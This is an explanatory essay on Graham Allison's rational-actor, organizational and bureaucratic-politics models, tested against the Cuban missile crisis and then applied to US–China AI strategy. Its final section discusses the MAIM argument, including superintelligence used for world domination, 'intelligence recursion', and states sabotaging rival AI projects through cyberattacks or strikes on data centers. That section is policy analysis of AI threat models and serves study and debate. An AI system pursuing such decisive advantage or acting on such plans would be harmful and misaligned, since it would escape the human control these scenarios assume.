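# Graham Allison's three decision models applied to AI lab and government choices

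## The three models and the missile crisis

Graham Allison's three decision models are different ways of explaining why a government acted as it did. Model I, the rational actor model, explains an action as a single actor's choice of the best means to its goals. Model II, organizational process, explains it as the output of organizations following established routines. Model III, bureaucratic politics, explains it as the result of bargaining among people with different positions, interests and power.

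Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, presented the models in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), a conference paper issued by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A shorter version with the same title appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 1969, followed by a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. The historian Philip Zelikow co-wrote the book's second edition (1999). All of these texts use the models to explain decisions in one case, the Cuban missile crisis. Outsiders face a similar problem when they want to know why a government restricted the sale of AI chips, or why an AI company dismissed its chief executive.

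### October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on Tuesday the 16th and convened a group of advisers, the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council), which debated in secret for the rest of the week. On the evening of Monday the 22nd he announced a naval blockade of military shipments to Cuba and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. The administration called it a "quarantine" because "blockade" caused trouble in international law. The blockade took effect on the 24th, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on the 28th. Kennedy put the odds of disaster at between one in three and even.

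Most people explain the US blockade of Cuba by asking what the United States wanted and how a blockade served that goal. Allison called this way of explaining Model I. He argued that analysts explain foreign policy through conceptual models, which they mostly leave unstated and few notice they are using. He claimed that most analysts rely on Model I and that two other models would improve their explanations. By a conceptual model he meant a set of assumptions, looser than a tested theory, about what counts as a puzzle, which evidence matters and what can be a cause. He compared it to a fishing net, whose mesh helps determine what is caught.

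Allison supported the second claim by comparing the work of prominent scholars. Hans Morgenthau attributed the First World War to the powers' fear of losing the balance of power. Thomas Schelling derived his propositions about nuclear deterrence from what a rational opponent could choose. Both explained events as the reasoned choices of whole nations, though they had little else in common. Allison conceded that he could not prove most analysts think this way, and he invited readers to check the literature they knew best.

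A chess analogy shows how the models differ. An observer sees the moves of a game on a screen but not who makes them. At first he will assume, as Model I does, that a single player is following a plan to win. After several games he might notice that the king's rook, bishop and their pawns repeatedly attack in the same fixed way. He might then suspect, as Model II does, that the player is a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine. Or he might see a black rook make a move that loses black a knight and gains the team nothing, but makes the rook the chief guardian of the "palace" on its side of the board. That would suggest Model III, in which several players share control of the pieces and bargain over each move.

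Allison picked the missile crisis because it ought to suit Model I best. A few men, facing a threat to the nation's existence, weighed the options and decided. If routines and bargaining mattered even here, they probably matter more in ordinary decisions. He also warned that his three accounts of the blockade were meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. A persuasive Model II story is therefore worth investigating, but it could still be false.

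### Model I: the rational actor

A Model I analyst explains an event as an *action* that a nation chose in order to solve a strategic problem. The analyst treats the nation as a unitary actor, with one set of goals, one set of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. Allison broke the decision into four parts. The goals are mostly national security and national interest. The options are the courses of action open to the nation. Each option has consequences, which count for or against it in light of the goals. The choice is the option whose consequences rank highest.

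Where outcomes are uncertain, Allison and Zelikow note, the rational chooser maximizes expected utility. In symbols, the actor picks the option $a$ that gives the largest value of

$$\sum_{c} p(c \mid a)\,u(c)$$

where $p(c \mid a)$ is the probability that option $a$ leads to consequence $c$, and $u(c)$ is the value the actor sets on that consequence. It follows that raising the cost of an option makes it less likely, and lowering the cost makes it more likely. The theory of deterrence builds on this. If each side can retaliate after a first strike, a nuclear attack becomes very costly and therefore improbable. Allison drew out a less comfortable result as well: a stable nuclear balance makes *limited* war more likely, because neither side expects the other to answer a small attack with a nuclear one.

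The analyst infers causes by running this calculation backwards. If a nation did something, it must have had goals that the action served, so the analyst looks for goals that make the action look like the best choice. In the 1968 version, the analyst imagines being in the nation's place, a procedure Schelling called "vicarious problem solving", and then gathers official statements, government papers and details of behavior that fit the inferred purpose. An outsider can do much of this from published material, which helps to explain the model's popularity. But Allison admitted that an imaginative analyst can always construct some rationale for what a government did.

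Model I explains the blockade by comparing six options. The first was to do nothing, on the argument that Americans already lived within range of missiles based in Russia. But the deployment would double the Soviet capacity to strike the United States and outflank its early-warning system, and Kennedy had publicly warned against it, so inaction would have made every other American commitment less credible. Diplomacy was too slow. The Soviets could veto any action by the UN Security Council while their crews finished the sites, and a summit would bring demands for concessions, such as removing American missiles from Turkey. A secret offer to Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, would not have worked because Soviet troops controlled the missiles.

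The remaining options all involved force. An invasion would have set American soldiers against some 20,000 Soviet troops and made a Soviet move against West Berlin more likely. A "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone looked attractive until the Air Force said it could not guarantee destroying them all. A strike large enough to be sure of preventing retaliation would have required at least 500 sorties and killed Russians. It would also have been a surprise attack like Japan's on Pearl Harbor.

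The blockade had serious faults too. It might provoke a counter-blockade of Berlin, its legality was doubtful, and it did nothing about the missiles already on the island. But it was firm without being hasty. It left the next move to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away, and it meant that any fighting would take place in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was overwhelmingly strong. If it failed, the United States could still take harsher steps. A Model I analyst concludes that the United States chose the blockade because it was the best option available, or even, as Allison puts it, the only real one.

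Allison wrote this account as an example of the standard explanation, close to the ones that Kennedy's aides Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger had published. It is coherent but takes much for granted. For example, it doesn't explain why the government found the missiles on 14 October, which left about a week to think, or who decided that an air strike meant 500 sorties.

### Model II: organizational process

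Model II treats government action as an organizational *output*. In this model, a government is a loose alliance of large organizations with leaders on top, and it mostly does what those organizations already know how to do. Allison's example is China's entry into the Korean War. In 1950, soldiers in platoons, within companies, within armies, advanced and fired according to the Chinese army's routines. The leaders' decision set those routines going, but they had that option only because a trained army that could reach Korea already existed.

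Governments divide their problems among departments, such as diplomacy, defense and intelligence, because no leader can attend to everything. Each organization needs power to match its responsibility, so it comes to focus on its own part of a problem and to guard its territory. To coordinate thousands of people, it relies on standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines for familiar tasks. A rehearsed cluster of these procedures is a "program", and the programs an organization has ready are its repertoire. The 1968 version compares a program to a play in American football. Eleven men cannot each do what seems best at the moment, so the quarterback calls a play they have practiced. The repertoire is always short. In 1914, the Russian tsar could mobilize his whole army or none of it because his organizations had no plan for partial mobilization.

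Organizations also learn slowly. When they face a new problem, they look for solutions close to the old one, and they prepare for standard scenarios that they devised themselves. Allison thought they could change sharply when money is plentiful and leaders are already committed to change, after a long budget shortage, or after a dramatic failure. Otherwise, leaders can disturb an organization without really controlling it. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the Navy was "like punching a feather bed".

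Model II infers that the best explanation of what an organization does at time $t$ is what it did at $t-1$, and that the best forecast for $t+1$ is what it is doing at $t$. Allison applies this rule to Pearl Harbor in the 1968 version. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and word that the local Japanese consul was burning papers, yet the Navy did that day exactly what it had done the day before. A Model I analyst has to suppose incompetence or conspiracy, while a Model II analyst sees routine. Showing that routine was the cause requires detailed knowledge of the particular organization's manuals, budgets and habits, and Allison acknowledged that few studies of government bodies in such detail existed.

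In the missile crisis the routines first explain a date. Kennedy himself doubted that he would have chosen as prudently had the photographs come a week later. They could also have come about three weeks sooner. On 19 September the board that headed the US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba, although several clues were already somewhere in the system:

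- Shipping analysts had recorded two Soviet lumber ships with large hatches riding high in the water, a sign of bulky but light cargo. Specialists knew that the Soviets were short of ships and read nothing into it.
- A refugee had reported a drunken boast by Castro's pilot that Cuba had atomic weapons. Staff in Florida had to check that report against a thousand others, which took about two weeks.
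- A CIA agent had seen the rear of a missile on 12 September. His report reached headquarters on the 21st, two days after the board met, because messages from agents usually took nine to twelve days.

Allison judged the board's estimate reasonable given the information it had. Faster reporting would have cost a lot of money or put agents in danger.

On 4 October the committee that approved spy flights ordered one over western Cuba, but the plane didn't fly until ten days later. The State Department feared an outcry if Cuba's defenders shot down a U-2, so it pressed for drones. The Defense Department wanted a uniformed Air Force pilot to fly the plane. The CIA answered that intelligence flights were its job and that its own U-2s were better equipped to evade missiles. They eventually compromised by training Air Force pilots to fly the CIA's planes. Allison called the delay "nearly inevitable"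 because the two organizations had long disputed who was responsible for such flights.

Routine also shaped the options. When ExComm members said "air strike", they meant a small, quick strike on the missiles. The Air Force started from an existing contingency plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and planned to bomb the missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the US naval base at Guantánamo. Its planners dismissed the smaller strike because American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, a closer study found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. Planners then added the smaller strike to the options, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

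The Navy also had its own plan for the blockade. On Tuesday the 23rd the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time, and according to published accounts Kennedy overruled the Navy and moved the line. Allison doubted that the line had moved. From the reported time and place of the first boarding, he calculated that the American destroyer must have been on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles out. His argument is ingenious but thin, because it rests on arithmetic from press statements and a journalist's book, and Allison himself called his reconstruction somewhat speculative. He had stronger evidence in a quarrel between Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy. When McNamara asked what the Navy would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, Anderson waved the manual of regulations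 at him and shouted that it was all in there.

### Model III: bureaucratic politics

The leaders of these organizations also disagree among themselves, so a Model III analyst treats a government's action as a *resultant*. The term comes from physics, where forces pulling in different directions can move a body in a direction that none of them points. Similarly, a government may act in a way that nobody intended.

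Allison calls the agents in this model players, meaning people in jobs. They include the president, the heads of departments, their staffs, the lower-level officials who frame most of the problems, and outsiders such as members of Congress and the press. Each player's stakes in the outcome include a view of the national interest, an organization to protect, favored programs, friends and a career. A player's power depends on bargaining advantages such as formal authority or expertise, the skill and will to use them, and what other players believe about both. Players choose which issues to contest because using power on a losing effort damages their reputation.

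The players act through action channels (called "circuits" in the 1968 text), the regular routes by which a government takes a given kind of decision. Weapons purchases, for example, go through the annual budget, while crisis responses go to the White House, State, Defense and the CIA. The channel determines who takes part, when and with what advantages, as well as which department will carry out the decision.

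The model's best-known maxim, which Allison credited to Don K. Price, is that where you stand depends on where you sit. In a dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble and the secretary of the Air Force praised it, and neither view surprised anyone. The maxim also applies to rank, since presidents try to keep their options open while officials below them push for commitment. Allison thought position predicts a person's stance well on budgets and procurement, but he said that people also bring "baggage" to a job and that personality is central to bureaucratic politics.

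The analyst infers causes by working out who the players were, what each wanted and how they bargained, while allowing for misunderstanding and error. The evidence is hard to get because documents seldom record bargaining, memoirs give a cleaned-up account of it, memories fade, and each participant knows only part of the story. The 1968 version quotes one practitioner who would choose even late and partial interviews over documents.

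The bargaining over Cuba began well before the photographs of Soviet missiles. Republicans had made the island their main issue for the congressional elections of November 1962. Kennedy answered by publicly denying that it held any offensive Soviet weapons, and on 13 September he promised to act if such weapons appeared. Khrushchev had privately assured him that they would not. When Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, his reaction was "He can't do that to me!" With his authority at stake, neither doing nothing nor a purely diplomatic approach would help him.

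His advisers saw other problems. McNamara at first argued that "a missile is a missile", wherever it stood, and that the deployment was not worth risking nuclear war over. The military chiefs saw a chance to remove Castro. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, passed a note saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime leader, had felt while planning Pearl Harbor.

Kennedy began the week wanting an air strike. Allison traced his shift to a blockade to several things that happened to coincide. McNamara saw that the president would insist on a strong response and fell back on the blockade. He had great standing in the cabinet, and his department would have to carry out whatever Kennedy chose. Robert Kennedy's moral case made it hard for his brother to order a strike without becoming what he had condemned. On Wednesday, while the president was away at a campaign engagement,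 Sorensen joined McNamara and Robert Kennedy, which united the three advisers the president trusted most. The supporters of a strike included the military chiefs and John McCone, the director of the CIA, and their support made the president hesitate. That evening Sorensen gave him a memorandum that included the Air Force's estimate that no strike could be surgical.

On Thursday night Kennedy tentatively chose the blockade, but the advocates of a strike did not give in. On Friday the chiefs delayed his departure for a campaign trip to argue for a strike again, and Kennedy told his brother and Sorensen to "pull the group together quickly". According to the 1968 version, Robert Kennedy declared at that day's meeting that the president could not possibly order an air strike, and Sorensen went off to draft a speech announcing a blockade. On Saturday the formal meeting of the National Security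 Council mostly ratified the coalition's choice. Allison thought an air strike would most probably have emerged if the players had been those of April 1961, when neither Robert Kennedy nor Sorensen took part in such decisions.

That is a bold counterfactual, and the narrative behind it draws on participants' recollections. Allison repeatedly cites a book by Sorensen, who led the winning side, for what happened in the week's meetings.

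Allison used Model II to explain why the Air Force produced its estimate and Model III to show what the blockade's supporters did with it. He left open why nobody in the ExComm tested the estimate in the first week. He did not regard the models as competing answers to the same question. In the 1968 version, he used Model I to address why the United States reacted strongly at all. He then treated a strong reaction as likely and used the other two models to address why it took the form of this blockade at this moment.

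### The 1999 edition

The second edition kept the book's structure, with a chapter on each model followed by a chapter applying it to the crisis, but most of the text was new. It renamed Model II from "organizational process" to "organizational behavior". The book calls Model I the "rational actor" model and Model III "governmental politics"; the articles of the 1960s called them "rational policy" and "bureaucratic politics".

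Allison and Zelikow also revised the models themselves. They added findings from psychology and game theory to Model I. In Model II they gave more attention to organizational culture and to how organizations create capabilities before they constrain them, since no president could consider a blockade without a navy. In Model III they put more emphasis on how well individual players perform and on group processes such as the framing of issues and groupthink, the pull toward agreement in a close-knit group. They argued that the models apply to businesses, universities and other organizations as well as to governments. They illustrate the models with a study group's dinner, which Model I explains by what the members like, Model II by what the restaurant can cook, and Model III by who got to choose the restaurant.

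The larger change was in the evidence. Kennedy had secretly taped most of the White House deliberations, and Zelikow and the historian Ernest May had transcribed the recordings. Other historians had worked in Soviet files, and the State Department had published classified papers. The tapes were especially useful for Model III, because analysts no longer had to rely on what participants remembered or chose to tell about the conversations Kennedy recorded. Allison and Zelikow acknowledged that the new material proved several explanations in the first edition wrong and others insufficient, but they still considered the basic structure sound. Critics, including the historian Barton Bernstein in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000), have disputed that judgment on both logical and factual grounds.

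## What logic and the historical record show about the models

Some objections to Allison's models would hold even if he had every fact about October 1962 right. In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), the political scientists Bendor and Hammond set most of the history aside and asked what each model assumes and whether its conclusions follow. They admired Allison's 1971 book but concluded that all three models needed substantial reformulation.

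### Assumptions and conclusions

Bendor and Hammond sort models of policymaking by four properties: whether there is one decision maker or several, whether several decision makers share goals, whether decision makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Complete information means knowing what has already happened and what will follow from any set of moves. The first three properties give six cells, each divided into an "a" half for complete information and a "b" half for incomplete information.

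| | Perfectly rational | Imperfectly rational |
|---|---|---|
| One decision maker | 1 (Model I, in 1a) | 2 |
| Many, shared goals | 3 | 4 (Model II at first sight, in 4b) |
| Many, conflicting goals | 5 (Model III at first sight, in 5b) | 6 (Models II and III on a closer reading, in 6b) |

Model I is easy to place because it has one perfectly rational actor, and Allison mostly wrote as if that actor knew what each option would bring. Model II seems to belong in 4b because it concerns people of limited capacity who follow simple rules to cope with an uncertain world. But Allison also described organizations with "parochial priorities" that offer leaders one real option between two extremes, which implies conflicting goals. He first presented the players in Model III as shrewd strategists, but then described them misreading one another, raising matters too late and running short of attention,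 as imperfectly rational people do. Models II and III can therefore both be placed in 6b.

This overlap makes it hard to say which model a piece of evidence supports. For example, analysts can describe the compromise over who should fly the U-2s as a truce between organizations guarding their territory or as a bargain, and nothing in the episode favors one description over the other.

Allison also left some useful cells empty. In cell 3, fully rational officials who want the same thing may still fail to coordinate because each sees a different part of the situation. At the height of the crisis, a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Kennedy reportedly remarked that "there is always some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word". Such a blunder can happen without rivalry between departments. Cell 2, a single actor of limited ability, would have been a good baseline. Allison went straight from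 a flawless individual to flawed organizations, so readers can't tell how much of the trouble comes from organization and how much from ordinary human limits.

Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison made Model I too weak for a fair comparison with the other models. He tended to look for one overriding goal behind an action. Out of five possible Soviet motives for sending the missiles, he picked the nuclear balance and treated the defense of Cuba as at most a side effect, although a rational government can want both. The 1971 model also left out uncertainty and an opponent's reactions, though Allison did discuss possible Soviet reactions when he analyzed the blockade.

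An opponent's reactions matter because each side's best choice then depends on what the other does. Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with a small game in which the United States inspects Cuba closely or casually and the Soviet Union sends missiles or doesn't. The United States gets 1 if close inspection catches missiles and −1 if it finds nothing. It gets −1 if casual inspection misses missiles and 2 if there were none to miss. The Soviet Union wants to send missiles only if inspection will be casual, and the United States wants to inspect closely only if missiles are coming. Whatever pair of moves they make, one side would rather have done something else. The only Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice, has both of them choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the Soviet Union sends missiles with probability $p$, the United States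 is indifferent between close and casual inspection when

$$p - (1-p) = -p + 2(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 3/5$. At this equilibrium, sending the missiles is no better for Moscow than holding back. An analyst who asked which goal made it the best move would be looking for something that isn't there.

The 1971 book therefore can't show that rational-actor explanations do worse than the others. But a richer Model I, in which a government may have several goals, some degree of patience and a taste for risk, gives analysts more ways to make any action look rational. Model I reasoning can suggest a motive, but confirming it takes other evidence. An essay on H-Diplo, an online forum for diplomatic historians, reports a dispute over whether Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba because of Berlin. Don Munton and David Welch consider that motive "by far the least plausible" because no testimony or document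 supports it, and Barton Bernstein repeatedly asked the essay's author for such evidence.

Model II's central forecast is that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it does today. Bendor and Hammond accept that people in organizations use simple rules, but deny that simple behavior follows. Let $x_t$ be a decision, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and suppose that an agency always gets its next decision by applying one fixed rule to the last:

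$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t(1-x_t)$$

With $k = 3.7$ and a first decision of 0.4, the rule gives 3.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.888. Applying it again gives 0.368, and the next values are 0.8605, 0.4441, 0.9134, 0.2926, 0.7658, 0.6636, 0.8259 and 0.5319. The series looks random, even though the rule involves no chance and uses only the previous decision. Someone who forecast each value by repeating the last one would be off by about 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

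Nobody claims that a real agency follows this equation, and Bendor and Hammond said their point was theoretical. But the example shows that we can't conclude anyone could have predicted what the Navy would do just because it had a manual. Allison's chess analogy has the same weakness. Chess has six kinds of piece with a few legal moves each, yet a common estimate puts the number of possible games at $10^{120}$. Large rulebooks also make prediction harder because several rules may fit one case, just as a lawyer who knows every precedent may not know which one the judge will apply.

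Bendor and Hammond also thought that Allison had reversed what his sources argued. Herbert Simon, whose work Model II draws on, held that routines free people's attention for whatever is new, and that organizations let people act *more* rationally than they could alone. The US Navy's Polaris missile office, for example, had several teams work separately on one key component. If each of three teams has an even chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is $1 - (1/2)^3$, or 7/8.

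Model III has too many causes. Allison let a player's stand depend on office, organization, personality, debts to outside groups and metabolism, and Bendor and Hammond called the result "an analytical kitchen sink". Because he didn't specify how these causes combine, the model rules out almost nothing. He also didn't properly separate conflicts over goals from conflicts over facts. ExComm members who all wanted the missiles gone and war avoided could still have argued fiercely about whether an air strike would work. People who share goals but disagree about facts have good reason to persuade one another, but much less reason to trade favors.

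### Kennedy's control of the decision

A president appoints his senior officials and can dismiss them, so it isn't obvious why he would have to bargain with them. Bendor and Hammond found two reasons in the older literature: subordinates may have allies elsewhere, especially in Congress, or they may know things that the president doesn't. Neither reason applies all the time. They cite a 1975 study by Kohl that tested several models of relations between presidents and their subordinates and found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

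Stephen Krasner had already centered his reply to Allison on presidential attention in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). He argued that Kennedy himself made the choices that mattered in the missile crisis. Only the president had the authority to rule out both inaction and diplomacy, and he did so at the outset. Krasner denied that the office forced this on him, since a different president might have accepted the political damage. Kennedy also overrode his advisers on 27 October, when he vetoed the ExComm's decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile site in response to the loss of a U-2 over Cuba.

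Krasner then examined the episodes that Allison had attributed to bureaucracy. One was the ten-day delay of the U-2 flight, which Allison blamed on the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force. But a U-2 attempted the flight on 9 October and failed when its engine flamed out, and bad weather caused further delay. The quarrel therefore explains only about five of the ten days.

A longer pause had also preceded the order. On 10 September the committee in charge restricted flights over western Cuba, because the Soviets had installed anti-aircraft missiles there and Nationalist China had recently lost a U-2. Losing another might have caused an outcry that ended the flights altogether, and would have embarrassed a president who was publicly defending patience. Krasner saw the committee as weighing benefits against drawbacks, much as in Model I.

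He was also unsure that the Air Force's pessimistic estimate was what ruled out an air strike. The Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by US-backed exiles in 1961, had taught Kennedy to distrust military promises. American planes flew 20 high-altitude missions over Cuba before his speech of 22 October and 85 low-level ones after it, which suggests that analysts were not certain they had found every missile. A more confident Air Force would also not have answered Robert Kennedy's moral objection. These are good reasons to think Kennedy might have chosen the blockade anyway, but they don't prove it.

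Krasner conceded that a president who is short of time may have to accept whatever options his organizations have ready. This complicates Allison's view of the crisis as the best case for Model I, because urgency can limit a leader to existing plans even as it concentrates power in his hands.

Most of Krasner's evidence came from Allison's own book. Later records support parts of his argument. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, points to the account of the 20 October meeting in the 1999 edition of Allison's book. Kennedy rejected a blockade combined with an offer to negotiate over American missiles in Turkey and Italy and the base at Guantánamo, and chose a blockade with an ultimatum. According to Model III, bargaining may produce an outcome that nobody intended, but Bendor and Hammond found no evidence in Allison's book that Kennedy preferred another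 option to the blockade.

The tapes are less helpful in explaining why Kennedy insisted on acting at all. He risked nuclear war over missiles that he knew did not dramatically alter the strategic balance, which Krasner had called the central mystery of the crisis. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, quotes what Kennedy told the ExComm on 16 October about his September warning: "Last month I should have said we don't care." Having given the warning, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. The remark suggests that the warning was a large part of why he acted. A Model I analyst can take this as concern for American credibility, and a Model III analyst can take it as a result of the election campaign, so the recording does not decide between the two models.

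Krasner found Allison more convincing on how the government carried out the blockade than on how it chose it. The Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers still didn't know that it had made contact with Soviet vessels. Kennedy followed details that presidents normally leave to others, but events still escaped his control. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how historians moved from early accounts of brilliant crisis management to seeing a "dangerous draw" that owed a good deal to miscalculation and luck.

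### Office and opinion

Krasner criticized the maxim that where you stand depends on where you sit. The military chiefs urged force, as the maxim implies, but their own secretary of defense began as one of the least warlike people in the room. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy brought in for the crisis, had no department to defend, and Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president. Krasner added that in the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense favored diplomacy while the secretary of state sided with the military.

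Allison could reply that he never thought office was everything, since people also bring "baggage" to their jobs. David Welch objected in 1992, as Hoyt reports, that this makes prediction impossible. If organizational, national, political and personal interests all count, nobody can say in advance when the organizational ones will prevail. Steve Smith, who had discussed the bureaucratic politics model in *Allison and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1980), later made the opposite criticism with Martin Hollis. According to *The Bureaucratic Politics Approach*, they charged that the model treats officials as "mere puppets" of their organizations. Both objections have force, but against different versions of the maxim. Smith and Hollis's applies if office fixes a person's view, in which case McNamara is a counterexample. Welch's applies if office is one influence among many, because the model is then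 compatible with any view McNamara or another official might hold.

Evidence from outside the missile crisis also does not support the strict claim that officials' roles determine the policies they favor. Hoyt cites work that found no tie between the two, including Edward Rhodes's 1994 study of the US Navy.

The 1999 edition rejected the idea that office determines a person's stand, but still held that office strongly influences it. Hoyt judged that Model III had changed only slightly. The new edition revised Models I and II more substantially, adding game theory to Model I and the creation of capabilities to Model II. These additions at least partly addressed two of Bendor and Hammond's main complaints. Bernstein contended that the new edition still did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

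### Generating hypotheses and testing them

In his defense, Allison had already warned in his 1969 article that his three accounts of the blockade were mainly meant to generate hypotheses. The models do this well. Model II led him to ask how long a refugee's report took to get through the intelligence system, which a Model I analyst would have had little reason to ask. Harrison Wagner, an early reviewer whom Bendor and Hammond quote, praised the book for turning up information that nobody else had thought to look for.

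But if the three accounts only suggest hypotheses, as this defense holds, the blockade can't count as evidence that routines or bargaining caused it, let alone that they drive other decisions. Even a successful prediction may lend little support to the model behind it. Allison proposed that in a nuclear crisis an ad hoc group around the president, rather than a formal body such as the National Security Council, will work out the central decisions. That may well be true, but Bendor and Hammond pointed out that nothing in the idea of bargaining implies it, so we would learn almost nothing about Model III from confirming it.

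A known outcome makes the problem worse. Suppose that Kennedy had ordered the air strike he favored at the beginning of the week. A Model I analyst would explain that only force could remove missiles already on the island. The Model II explanation would start from the Air Force's existing plan for a massive attack, and the Model III explanation from the strike's powerful supporters. Each model would fit the opposite decision about as well as it fits the real one. In terms of probability, evidence $E$ changes the odds between a model $M$ and a rival $M'$ as follows:

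$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(M' \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid M')} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(M')}$$

If both models fit either decision equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and learning that Kennedy chose the blockade barely changes the odds between them. Even a lot of supporting detail helps less than it seems to, because an analyst who knows the outcome also chooses which memos and disputes to include.

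A real test of the models would need a detail that one model makes likely and another makes unlikely, preferably stated before anyone looks at the record. Kim and Martín (2021) came closer to such a test in *At the Brink of Nuclear War*. They derived two competing hypotheses about what a defender does once nuclear deterrence has failed, then used Kennedy's recordings to compare how well each explained his decisions. They still knew how the crisis ended, but stating both hypotheses in advance at least made it possible for the evidence to count against one of them.

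The quality of the record limits any such test. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) examined a study that had linked good decision procedures to good outcomes in international crises. He traced the study's problems mainly to sources on the missile crisis that newer evidence had shown to be incomplete. The missile crisis may also be a poor guide to other cases. The military historian Eliot Cohen argued that it was unrepresentative of postwar crises, according to a report from the United States Institute of Peace.

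Hoyt proposed using Model III only when three conditions hold: a group makes the decision, no single member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. He thought the missile crisis did not meet the second condition because Kennedy could decide by himself, and he doubted that it met the first for much the same reason. This counts against Allison's account of the blockade more than against the model, which may still work where power is more evenly spread. Hoyt expected the model to fit cabinet governments and oligarchies better.

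## US–China AI decisions: strategic theory and officials' accounts

Writers on the US–China AI rivalry often reason as Model I analysts do. Officials who took part in AI decisions describe a less orderly process, though nearly all of those who have spoken are American.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, made a Model I argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rival powers would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument and answered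 its critics. It goes roughly like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons fast enough to overpower its rivals, and might even escape nuclear retaliation.
2. Rivals could not trust its promises, so they would treat its project as a threat to their survival.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Rivals would look out for it.
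4. Rivals could stop it, because frontier AI needs huge data centers that are hard to bury, labs have poor security, and the supply chain for chips is fragile.
5. Each state would therefore threaten sabotage, from covert operations and cyberattacks up to physical strikes.
6. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt.

The claims about detection, threats and restraint all treat the state as a unitary actor. But someone in the government has to notice the rival's progress, someone has to decide to act on it, and the rival has to understand the resulting threat as that government's settled policy.

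In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold questioned whether governments can reliably detect a rival's progress toward superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress may also come from better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior US policymakers said they were surprised. A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or sabotage a stockpile of chips that its rival had bought for an ordinary cloud service. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that their proposals for transparency and verification would reduce it. Their reply is fair, but a rival that expects to go unnoticed still has less reason to hold back.

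Other critics doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that it is already the job of intelligence agencies to spy on a rival's AI projects and of cyber commands to prepare attacks on its data centers. This is a good Model II argument that governments would prepare, but it doesn't show that a president would order an attack. In 1962 Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba even though the US Air Force had a plan for bombing it.

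Three scholars at RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected to the last step on Model I's own terms. A state that halts its program under threat loses about as much as a state whose program is sabotaged. Suppose that sabotage stops an attempt with probability $q$, that success is worth $V$, and that a failed attempt costs $C$ more than halting would have. If halting counts as zero, the threat deters only when

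$$qC > (1-q)V$$

If $C$ is close to zero, as the objection implies, no value of $q$ below 1 is enough. Even if sabotage works nine times in ten, $C$ has to exceed a ninth of $V$. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that states should tie their threats to especially risky methods such as recursion. A rival could then avoid sabotage by forgoing those methods and keep the rest of its AI program, so it would give up much less by holding back. They added that a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection.

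Critics also questioned whether states could agree on what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasted MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM*, called the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence can work without precise lines, as it has against cyberattacks on the US power grid, and that if talks fail, an early act of sabotage can serve as a warning. But the warning works only if the other side can tell that the government intended it, and forces can act before their leaders know, as the US Navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines in 1962 showed.

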